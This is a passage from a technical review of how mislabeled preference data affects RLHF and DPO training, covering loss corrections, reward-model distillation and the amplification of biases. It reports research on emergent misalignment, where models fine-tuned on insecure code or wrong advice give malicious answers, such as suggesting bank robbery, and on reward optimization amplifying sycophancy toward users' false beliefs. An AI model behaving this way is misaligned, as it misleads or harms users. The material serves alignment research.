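Suppose a policy has learned from other food-safety questions to favor the correct answer about rice by a margin of 3. A correctly labeled pair then has a weight of 0.05 and a mislabeled one 0.95, or 20 times as much. If 10% of the labels on such pairs are wrong, the mislabeled pairs supply 69% of the total weight, and the margin Δ shrinks until the two sides balance. This happens when 0.9 σ(−Δ) = 0.1 σ(Δ), which gives Δ = log 9, or about 2.2. The flip-rate formula predicts the same reduced gap for a reward model.

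The balance requires many labels on similar pairs. Without them, DPO can memorize an isolated mistake, just as reward-model training can.

The reward-model loss weights pairs in the same way. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, write both losses as −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the difference in scores for a reward model, so both have the derivative σ(Δ) − 1. They note that mislabeled pairs often have large negative margins, which makes both kinds of model prone to overfitting them.

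### How far performance falls as flips increase

The most cited measurements date from 2024. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used DPO to train a model with 770 million parameters, small even then, on summarization and dialogue. A reward model with 11 billion parameters served as the truth. For each prompt, the starting model wrote eight answers, which the researchers grouped into four pairs and labeled with the reward model's choices. They then corrupted the labels in one of three ways:

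- **Random flips** reversed each label with a fixed probability.
- **Stochastic noise** reversed labels more often when the two scores were close, like a rater who wavers over similar answers.
- **Gaussian noise** added a random error to each score before the comparison, to imitate an inaccurate reward model.

The measure was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the true reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the starting model's. Below 30% noise, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. The abstract gives only the steepest figure, a 30-point loss for ten points of noise, and *When Human Preferences Flip* repeats it without its context. That figure applies near 50% noise, where labels are random, and a defensible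 estimate for HH-RLHF is far lower, at about 20%.

The three types of noise did similar harm at equal rates. That result doesn't extend to shared misconceptions, because the errors in all three types were independent of one another and didn't favor a particular kind of answer.

Gao and colleagues also tried raising β or the dropout rate (the share of the network that training randomly switches off at each step), but this generally failed to help and sometimes hurt. Discarding pairs with a small score gap worked well against stochastic and Gaussian noise, even though the best threshold removed over half the data. It did nothing against random flips, which affect clear and close pairs equally often. The filter used scores from the true reward model, which no developer has, so the results show the most that such a filter could achieve.

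*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) explains why such curves start flat and end steep. Im and Li analyze a limited number of training steps, as in practice, instead of assuming that training runs until the loss stops falling. They represent each prompt by the vector that the model computes from it. Prompts with opposite correct responses form two clusters on a sphere, and training places a boundary between them. Flipped labels disturb the boundary, but few test cases end up on the wrong side if the clusters are tight and far apart.

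For such data, they prove that the error rate stays close to zero as long as

ε ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) ),

where N is the number of labels and γ measures how tight the clusters are. The O(·) hides a constant, so the formula shows how the tolerable flip rate changes, not its exact value. For looser clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), so halving γ requires about four times as many. Near ε = ½, the error rate climbs toward 50% in roughly a straight line.

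Simulations with 512-dimensional data followed this pattern. Im and Li then trained Llama models on statements that do or do not express a given attitude, flipping up to half the labels. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions". In Llama 3.1 8B, the distance between the two groups of vectors was 18.3 for the first attitude and 5.1 for the second. An instruction-tuned version of the model, which separated the groups better for both attitudes, tolerated more flipped labels, and a smaller model with less separation tolerated fewer. The results were similar for DPO and two related losses. These tasks are much simpler than choosing between two long answers, so the measured tolerance probably does not carry over to such choices, though the dependence on separation may.

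They expect the theorem to hold when the flip rate varies by example, with the average rate in place of ε. It would fail if the errors were concentrated on one subject. If food safety makes up 5% of a dataset and 60% of the food safety labels are wrong, those errors add only three percentage points to the average flip rate, but a model that learns from those labels gets food safety wrong.

### Correcting the DPO loss for flips

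If the flip rate is known, a developer can change the loss so that the flips cancel on average. Chowdhury and colleagues replace the loss for each pair with

[(1 − ε) L(as labeled) − ε L(flipped)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why this works, write L for the loss with the true label and L′ for the loss with the reverse. The recorded label is true with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, so the numerator averages

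(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L − εL′] + ε[(1 − ε)L′ − εL] = [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L = (1 − 2ε)L.

The L′ terms cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, meaning its average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. Label smoothing adds the L′ term instead of subtracting it, so its average differs from the clean loss.

In the researchers' main test, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. Reviews from the model trained with the corrected loss scored 0.99, the same as with ordinary DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, ordinary DPO ended at 0.88 after dipping to 0.72, and label smoothing ended at 0.83. The correction also helped when the labels were first used to train a reward model, raising the final policy's score from 0.78 to 0.94. But the test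 conditions were favorable, because the flips were random at a single rate and every pair had a clear right answer after the researchers dropped those with nearly equal scores.

With real data, nobody knows ε. Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation, but the validation labels have flips of their own. A wrong guess, ε̂, has a definite effect. If an answer wins a share q of the recorded comparisons, the corrected loss aims for a win probability of

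(q − ε̂) / (1 − 2ε̂).

If careful raters would all agree on a pair and the true flip rate is 20%, then q = 0.8. Guessing a flip rate of 20% gives the correct target of 100%. Guessing 10% gives 87.5%, which corrects for only part of the noise. Guessing 30% gives 125%, which is impossible, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and training never converges. The same happens with any pair that the model fits separately from the others, because a single label makes q either 1 or 0. The proofs avoid this by assuming a limit on the size of the model's parameters.

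A flip rate that varies by example causes a worse problem. On the rice question, the correct answer wins only 40% of the recorded comparisons. Correcting for 20% random flips lowers the target to (0.4 − 0.2)/0.6, or 33%. The correction strengthens the majority's misconception because it treats it as a true preference weakened by noise.

### Newer corrections

Wang, Liu and colleagues correct the model's prediction instead of the loss. If the model gives the labeled winner a true win probability of σ(Δ), and flips occur at rate η, the probability of seeing the recorded label is (1 − η)σ(Δ) + ησ(−Δ). Taking −log of this and dropping a constant gives their loss, UDPO:

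−log[(e^Δ + a)/(e^Δ + 1)], with a = η/(1 − η).

Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the same likelihood and set it aside because its average over the flips does not equal the clean loss. *When Human Preferences Flip* uses this likelihood with a separate flip rate for each example. It proves that, if the flip rates are correct, the resulting loss and the clean loss reach their minimum in the same place, even though their values can differ.

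In practice, the corrections differ in how much weight they give each pair. The table shows these weights at an assumed flip rate of 20%. A negative weight trains the model against the label.

| Loss | Margin 3 (model agrees with label) | Margin 0 | Margin −3 (model disagrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| DPO with label smoothing | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues' correction | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
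| UDPO | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Chowdhury and colleagues' correction gives every pair more weight, including the mislabeled ones, and relies on averaging across pairs to cancel out the errors. UDPO largely ignores pairs that strongly contradict the model. This protects a model that is already right but, as with SelectiveRM, not one that makes the same mistake as the raters.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested these losses on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and on Reddit summaries (TL;DR). They flipped up to 40% of the labels, in addition to any errors already there. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred Llama 3.2 3B's answers after this training to its answers before it.

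| Loss | HH-RLHF, 0% / 20% / 40% added flips | TL;DR, 0% / 20% / 40% added flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 85.3 / 80.2 / 70.9 | 69.6 / 61.0 / 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 / 89.3 / 80.0 | 86.5 / 80.3 / 69.3 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues' correction | 88.0 / 89.3 / 84.4 | 85.9 / 83.5 / 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 / 88.2 / 81.6 | 86.8 / 84.3 / 82.9 |
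| UDPO | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 |

UDPO has the best average, 85.9% against 71.4% for DPO, but much of that gain does not depend on modeling flipped labels. IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin, averages 81.8% with no term for labeling mistakes.

The paper also claims that developers need not know the flip rate, since UDPO still finds the right solution if they guess too high. But the proof assumes that every true preference is certain. Where people differ in taste, guessing too high distorts the policy. For example, if 60% of people sincerely prefer a short answer and the developer assumes 40% of labels are flipped, training pushes the policy to treat the short answer as certain to win.

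*RE-PO*, a method presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, estimates the reliability of the labels during training. It uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between using the current policy to estimate the probability that each label is correct and training the policy with those probabilities as weights. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time, and the policy gives the response they preferred only a 5% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the label has a 17% chance of being correct, so it gets little weight in training.

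*RE-PO* (2025) reports gains of up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers. With Llama 3 8B, its method scored 44.1 and 46.2 on the benchmark's two measures, compared with 41.3 and 42.6 for DPO with label smoothing and 37.3 and 35.4 for Chowdhury and colleagues' correction. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that Chowdhury's correction did better than label smoothing, so the ranking of these methods depends on the data and the test. The guarantee that RE-PO recovers the annotators' true reliability assumes a perfectly calibrated policy, so it doesn't cover a policy that has absorbed a misconception.

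### When demonstrations and comparisons are both unreliable

All of these corrections start from a reasonably good model and faulty comparisons. In practice, the raters who make those comparisons may also write the demonstrations, with the same gaps in their knowledge. Ye and colleagues simulated this by having a small model write the demonstrations for SFT and another version of it choose between answers for DPO. A small model's mistakes come from faulty reasoning, so they follow patterns, unlike randomly flipped labels.

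DPO improved the model little or not at all after SFT, and sometimes made it worse. On the mathematics problems, with a 2-billion-parameter model supervising a 7-billion-parameter one, accuracy fell from 35.9% after one round of DPO to 34.1% after four. It also fell with Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, from 35.7% to 33.9%, and with label smoothing, from 35.9% to 35.3%. DPO did improve the model, even from the same faulty starting point, when a checker with access to the right answers made the comparisons instead.

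Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the KL coefficient, β. With faulty comparisons, a small β let the policy fit the supervisor's mistakes, so only a large β gave any improvement. But a large β also kept the policy close to the SFT model, whose mistakes it needed to unlearn. Gao and colleagues had found that raising β did not help, but they started from β = 0.5, which was already high. In Ye and colleagues' later study with human raters, β = 0.1 worked best.

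Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it did not train on, so that it cannot repeat memorized mistakes.
3. Ask the supervisor to choose between each new answer and the original demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstrations that lost, up to 15% of the dataset per round, and retrain the pretrained model from scratch.

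On the same mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 36.5% after the first round to 38.5% after the third, then fell to 37.9%. The method also beat DPO in the other three simulated settings. The supervisor's choices were necessary, since replacing demonstrations without them made the models worse on every task.

A study with people gave similar results. Online workers wrote 1,000 demonstrations, with one to two minutes for each. When asked to explain the term "random forest", one worker described a forest missing from maps. A second worker later replaced this with a model's correct explanation of the machine-learning method. Refinement again improved the model more than DPO did. But refinement works only if the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time, and raters who believe in reheating the rice would not do that.

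### Wrong answers on one subject, bad behavior on others

Faulty labels can also damage a model's behavior on subjects the labels don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), found the same effect with ordinary bad advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. On 44 test questions, every model trained on wrong answers showed broad misalignment, and none of those trained on correct answers did. When asked for quick ways to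 make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers, which raters are more likely to miss, had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

To find the cause, the researchers looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that had grown stronger during fine-tuning. They call the most influential one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. This suggests that GPT-4o had already learned from its pretraining text to imitate malicious characters, and that training on wrong answers made it do so more often.

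Nearly all of this evidence comes from training sets in which every answer is wrong. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that when correct and wrong answers are mixed, the effect depends on the share that are wrong. Ouyang, T and Jin found that moral alignment noticeably worsened only when more than 75% of the answers in finance, health or law were wrong, and that mixing correct and wrong coding answers had no effect on it. The models' scores in the subjects themselves dropped at lower shares of wrong answers, so a developer would probably notice bad advice about finance before any general change in character.

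The effect of adding correct data also depends on the type of data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) added unrelated chat data to bad financial, medical or sports advice, which reduced misalignment only slightly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used correct data much closer to the bad data, mixing misaligned recipes with benign ones of the same form. The models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions at any mixture. When the questions included cues related to the bad recipes, the models gave misaligned answers, and did so more often the larger the share of bad data. Standard tests may therefore overstate how much wrong data a model can tolerate.

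The same doubt applies to repairs such as that of Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, who fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code by training on 200 benign examples, but measured this on general questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds that many comparisons between datasets don't account for training settings such as the learning rate, so a dataset may look more harmful only because the model learned it more thoroughly.

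Most of the wrong answers in these studies also came from a model instructed to be wrong. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned models on natural data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

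## Whether passing labels through a reward model loses or repairs information

RLHF and DPO can start from the same comparisons, but in RLHF the policy never trains on them. It trains on the scores of a reward model, which has already reduced the comparisons to a scoring rule. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that this ought to be a handicap. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that no computation on a dataset can add to what the dataset reveals about the world. If T is the true preferences, D the recorded labels and r the reward model trained on them, then

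I(T; r) ≤ I(T; D),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Having the policy write new answers doesn't help, because the same reward model scores them and no person adds a judgment. Yet two-stage training usually beats purely direct training in published comparisons, and developers of the most capable models almost always use it.

The inequality is less damaging than it looks, because the same limit applies to a DPO policy, which is also computed from the labels. A summary can also be more useful than the data behind it. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time, even though it doesn't show who voted for what. A reward model that pools labels on similar questions can cancel scattered mistakes in the same way. But it can't learn about the toxin in leftover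 rice from labels that don't reflect it. It may have learned about the toxin in pretraining, but so may a DPO policy that starts from the same pretrained model.

### When both routes give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the detour changes nothing. The argument has three steps:

1. A reward model is the scoring rule r that makes the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula.
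2. DPO maximizes the same probability, using β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as the score. If the reward model and the policy can express the same set of scoring rules, both searches find the same best rule.
3. Reinforcement learning turns r into the policy π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z. The score implied by that policy is r again, apart from a constant for each prompt, so it is the policy DPO had already found.

The theorem requires the two sets of scoring rules to match and both training stages to reach their exact optimum. With a reference model, the network must also be able to represent the best policy. The amount of data and the range of answers it covers don't matter.

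The argument doesn't assume that the labels are right, so under these conditions RLHF and DPO inherit the same errors. On the rice question, DPO would give the wrong answer as often as RLHF, 84% of the time at β = 0.25. Wang, Liu and colleagues likewise show that when labels are flipped at random, the best reward model and the best DPO policy satisfy the same equation, with the true preference shrunk by the same amount.

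They also show that random flips don't destroy the information. If g is the gap fitted to flipped labels and a = ε/(1 − ε), the gap that clean labels would have given is

log[(e^g − a)/(1 − a e^g)].

At ε = 0.3, the formula corrects a fitted gap of 0.49 to 1.39, the true gap for a pair on which careful raters split 80–20. It also works for a DPO policy, with the policy's implied score gap in place of g. In both cases it requires a known flip rate and a nearly perfect fit, because the denominator approaches zero for pairs on which careful raters almost all agree, and this magnifies any error in g.

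### Why the detour can still help

A typical reward model is a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, so the two sets of scoring rules should roughly match in practice. Swamy and colleagues tested whether the results also matched, using open Pythia models and the Reddit summarization data. They trained one policy by ordinary DPO on the human comparisons. To train a second policy, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both policies used the same starting model, optimizer and settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained through the reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

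Their explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that a good answer is easier to recognize than to produce. They give the example of a maze. To recognize a successful run, it is enough to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one a policy needs the right direction at every junction. A language model faces a junction at every word. The value of a next word depends on everything that could follow it:

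Q(next word) = log Σ exp(r(completed answer)),

where the sum covers every completion that begins with the words so far and then this one. A reward model only has to learn r. A DPO policy has to learn Q, which can be far more complicated even when r is simple.

Two-stage training would then need fewer labels because it searches fewer policies. The first stage fits a simple scoring rule to the labels, and the second considers only policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas DPO searches among all policies. Narrowing the search adds no information, so Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited labels.

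### Tests on summaries

Several other explanations fit their experiments less well. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra training examples simply make optimization easier. The advantage also doesn't seem to depend on reward models being better at using varied data, because a reward model trained on summaries from a single model still improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same data. Both routes used the same penalty for moving away from the reference model, so that penalty can't explain the whole gap.

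Another possibility is that reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues found that they do, but that they also do better on familiar kinds of answers. On held-out comparisons of familiar kinds, an ordinary reward model predicted the labels best, followed by a policy used as a scoring rule and then a DPO policy with its reference model. The ranking was the same when each picked the best of many new summaries. This fits the idea that a policy is harder to learn than a reward model, though other differences in training could contribute.

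Three further experiments tested the generation-verification gap itself:

- **Smaller reward models.** A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one of equal size, which suggests that scoring summaries is fairly simple.
- **Two-word summaries.** When the policy had only two words to write, generation was about as easy as verification. A round of training through a reward model then improved the DPO policy by about 1 point at most.
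- **A complicated score.** The researchers replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary written by a person. To score a summary correctly, a reward model would have to know the reference, and a policy that knew it could simply copy it. Here the reward model gave no improvement at all.

The last two results match the prediction, but they could have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of them and new samples add less. And a reward model that can't see the reference summary will probably predict ROUGE-L badly, so its feedback would help little under any theory. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

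### From simpler rules to fewer label errors

None of these experiments used deliberately flipped labels, so the idea that a reward model also filters out mistakes is an inference. The argument would be that an isolated flipped label contradicts any simple rule that fits its neighbors. A reward model that learns a simple rule would therefore not fit the flipped label, whereas a policy with a more complicated target may fit it along with everything else.

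Even if this is right, it applies only to scattered errors. The rule "prefer the answer that agrees with the user" is much simpler than the facts about which foods are safe to reheat. If most raters follow it, a reward model that favors simple rules will learn it quickly. Training might then even generalize a bias that raters showed only on some subjects.

### When one of the models is too limited

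The equivalence theorem also fails if one of the models can't represent what it needs to. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) works out which route does better in each case, assuming unlimited clean labels and perfect training. It measures a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true scores | Reward model cannot |
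|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win; equal if both express the same scoring rules |

When only the policy model is too limited, RLHF still learns the true scores and then finds the best policy that model can represent. DPO selects the policy whose implied scores best predict the labels, which can be a worse one. When only the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimizes the wrong scores, while DPO can still find the best policy.

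It is hard to tell which of these cases applies to a real system. InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, which might suggest that the reward model limited the system. But Shi and colleagues argue, much like Swamy and colleagues, that the policy needs to be larger because its target is harder to learn.

In small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the researchers limited the policy by freezing half of its layers and limited the reward model by training only its last layers. They used an existing reward model as the ground truth. RLHF did better than a version of DPO that trains on fresh samples when only the policy was limited, but worse when only the reward model was limited. RLHF also did worse when both were limited, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model.

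They also prove that RLHF can need fewer labels than DPO even if neither model is too limited. Suppose an answer has d measurable features, but only k of them affect the first word's contribution to the true reward. With n labels, the squared error of the reward model's score gaps can fall to about k log(d)/n, while DPO's stays at about d/n because the value of future words depends on the other features too. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, DPO's squared error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants.

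The proof covers only two-word answers, and the reward model reaches this error with a training method that limits it to k features. A computationally efficient alternative has a proven rate of √(k log(d)/n), which is no better than d/n at the sample sizes where the limit on DPO applies. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method. But in an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, an ordinarily trained reward model learned more from small samples than DPO did.

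Random flips can make the labels inconsistent with any scoring rule. Suppose A beats B by a true score gap of 1.39, and B beats C by the same amount, so A beats C by 2.77. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the first two gaps each shrink to 0.49, which adds up to 0.98, but the gap between A and C shrinks to 0.74. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, however large the network is. A reward model and a DPO policy can then only approximate the labels. If they can express the same scoring rules and train to the exact optimum, the equivalence theorem implies that they reach the same approximation.

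### Corrupted and privatized labels

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, analyze both routes under two kinds of label error. An adversary changes a fraction α of the labels after inspecting the data, and a privacy mechanism flips each label at random with a known probability ε, so that no single label reveals what a rater chose. The learner corrects for the random flips, as in Chowdhury and colleagues' version of DPO, but doesn't know which labels the adversary changed.

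For a model with d parameters, trained on n labels, they prove that the loss in true reward is at most a constant times

- √α + √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), if the corruption comes before the privacy flips;
- √α/(1 − 2ε) + √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), if it comes after them.

More labels shrink the second term, so the error from random flips eventually disappears. The first term remains however much data the developer collects. If the dataset covers every kind of answer reasonably well, √α in the first term is replaced by α, which is much smaller than √α when few labels are corrupt. At α = 1%, the term falls from 0.1 to 0.01, before other factors.

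Protecting privacy at the moment of rating makes any later tampering more damaging, because the correction for the privacy flips also amplifies the tampering. At ε = 0.3, the correction turns labels of 1 and 0 into 1.75 and −0.75, as in CleanRM, so an adversary who changes a 0 to a 1 after the flips moves the corrected label by 2.5. If the adversary acts before the flips, they dilute the change as they do the honest labels, and it moves the corrected label by only 1 on average.

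Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained GPT-2 with corrected DPO on 1,697 synthetic comparisons about financial risk. With 10% of labels corrupted and about 38% flipped for privacy, the win rate over the starting model was 64.4% when the corruption came before the privacy flips and 58.6% when it came after. They did not train an RLHF policy for comparison.

In the theory, the terms for label errors are the same for RLHF and DPO, and only their multiplier differs. The RLHF multiplier depends on how well the data covers the answers of one good policy, while the DPO multiplier depends on how well the data covers those of every policy in the class, which is a much stronger requirement. But the RLHF result applies to a cautious version that judges each policy by the least favorable reward model consistent with the data. Ordinary RLHF uses a single reward model and has a guarantee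 only when coverage is good throughout. These results are upper limits on the damage, so a smaller limit for one method doesn't prove that it does better in practice.

### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Swamy and colleagues' two-stage policy differed from the DPO policy in two ways, since it trained on a reward model's judgments and also on new answers. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, changed only the first. They trained a reward model on the comparisons, then trained the policy on the same pairs of answers to reproduce the reward model's score gaps. For answers y₁ and y₂, the loss is

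(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β log[π(y₁|x) π_ref(y₂|x) / (π(y₂|x) π_ref(y₁|x))])².

DPO has no such target. Fisch and colleagues prove that if each answer appears in only one pair and the policy is flexible enough to fit every pair separately, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows without limit. A larger β slows this growth but doesn't cap it. If the label is wrong, training drives the probability of the correct answer toward zero. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so the chosen answer can also become rare if the rejected one becomes even rarer.

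Distillation can keep a policy from learning a mislabeled answer. Suppose a rater mislabels one question about leftover rice, but the labels on similar questions lead the reward model to score the correct answer 0.5 higher. DPO pushes the policy toward the wrong answer, while distillation trains it to match the reward model's 0.5 gap in favor of the correct one. This repair works only if the reward model hasn't memorized the mistake and the labels on similar questions are mostly right.

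The experiments did not test this kind of repair. Fisch and colleagues first trained a separate reward model on the Reddit summarization data and relabeled the data with its scores, which they treated as the truth. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. This selection creates a misleading link between length and quality even though every label is correct by the separate model's standard.

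Distillation beat both DPO and IPO when longer summaries won half the time or less. This condition was harder because the true scores favored longer summaries. The best method there generally trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases and optimized the policy for the least favorable of them. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, a single distilled reward model did best.

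That method requires the developer to know which bias to vary. The researchers saw no gain when they instead built the group from copies of one reward model saved at different points in training. On ordinary helpfulness data with no added bias, the advantage was small. The five-model version beat DPO in 49.7% of direct comparisons and lost 46.9%, while a single distilled reward model tied with DPO, with 48.2% wins and 48.2% losses.

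### Both routes on the same flipped labels

Very few experiments compare RLHF and DPO on the same flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues ran the closest to a like-for-like test by including RLHF in their film-review experiment. They trained a reward model on the same pairs, then trained the policy with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table compares the final sentiment scores.

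| Training labels and loss | DPO | Reward model, then PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, no correction | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, corrected for the flip rate | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Without a correction, the policy trained with a reward model (PPO) scored lower than the one trained directly on the labels (DPO). This counts against the idea that simple scoring rules filter out flipped labels, because "positive is better" is about as simple as a rule can be. But the result is weak evidence in either direction. The DPO policy trained for 1,000 steps and the PPO policy for one pass over the data, so their amounts of training weren't comparable. The DPO score was also unstable, and at its lowest during training it was below PPO's final score. With label smoothing, PPO scored higher than DPO.

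Recent work on flipped labels mostly compares direct methods. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a policy trained by DPO on UltraFeedback with 10% of the labels flipped won 45.9% of comparisons against one trained on the original labels, where 50% would mean no damage. With 30% flipped, it won 34.5%. The experiment compares DPO with several more robust variants, as does *When Human Preferences Flip*. Such results show how quickly DPO deteriorates, but not whether a reward model would have reduced the damage.

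One of Swamy and colleagues' experiments could be adapted to test whether a reward model repairs label errors. They had GPT-4o label pairs of summaries from a single model and trained a reward model on those labels. A policy trained on the reward model's judgments of summaries from that same model did about as well as one trained directly on GPT-4o's labels. The labels contained no added errors, so the reward model had little to repair. If the researchers first flipped 20% or 30% of the labels and the policy trained on the reward model's judgments then did better than the one trained directly on the labels, that would be direct evidence of repair.

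## How optimizing against a reward model enlarges its errors

A biased reward model does harm only when its scores are used to select answers. Policy training uses them this way, and it can turn a slight bias into a common behavior. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the condition under which a behavior spreads.

Let g be 1 for an answer that shows the behavior and 0 for any other. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers to the prompt. After training, the rate of the behavior is therefore the reference model's average of g · exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the rate before training gives

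change in rate = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z.

The covariance is positive if answers that show the behavior have a higher exp(r/β), on average, than answers that don't. So a behavior becomes more common exactly when it covaries, under the starting model, with the exponentiated reward. The same result in terms of odds is

odds after training = odds before × m₁/m₀,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among the reference model's answers that show the behavior, and m₀ is the average among the rest. This holds for any behavior, but Shapira and colleagues apply it to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

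### How a 55–45 preference takes over a model

Suppose raters compare answers that agree with a mistaken user to answers that correct the user, and choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. With enough labels, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores the agreeing answer log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 higher, or slightly less if randomly flipped labels have shrunk the gap. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, m₁/m₀ is exp(0.2/β), the raters' odds of choosing the agreeing answer raised to the power 1/β.

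At β = 0.1 that power is ten, and the odds of agreeing rise 7.4-fold. If the starting model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing rise from 0.25 to 1.86, a rate of 65%.

| β | Odds multiply by | Agreement, starting from 20% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 36% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% | 7.0% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% | 36% |

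The trained model's rate of 65% is higher than both the starting model's 20% and the raters' 55%, so training has amplified the error. If the raters had split evenly, the rate would have stayed at 20%. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so an ideal DPO policy would also agree 65% of the time, which means the amplification comes from the strength of the optimization rather than from the use of a separate reward model.

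Shapira and colleagues note that training has little to amplify when the starting model is confident in what it knows, regardless of what the user believes. But the last column shows that strong enough optimization can make even a habit that starts at a rate of 1% common.

When optimization is weak, a developer can spot the problem by comparing the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers, because the rate of agreement changes roughly in proportion to the gap between the two averages. Shapira and colleagues prove that this gap equals the raters' average log-odds of choosing agreement, provided the Bradley-Terry model fits the comparisons. If the fit is imperfect, agreeing answers still score higher on average as long as the raters' bias is large enough relative to the fitting error.

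Strong optimization can make a type of answer more common even when its average score is lower. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat correcting ones 60% of the time, while the tenth is so gushing that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then score slightly lower on average than correcting ones. But at β = 0.1 the policy drops the gushing answers and favors the other agreeing ones, which raises the odds of agreeing about 52-fold. If the policy starts out agreeing 20% of the time, that rate rises to 93%.

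### What public reward models favor

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreeing with the user. They took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

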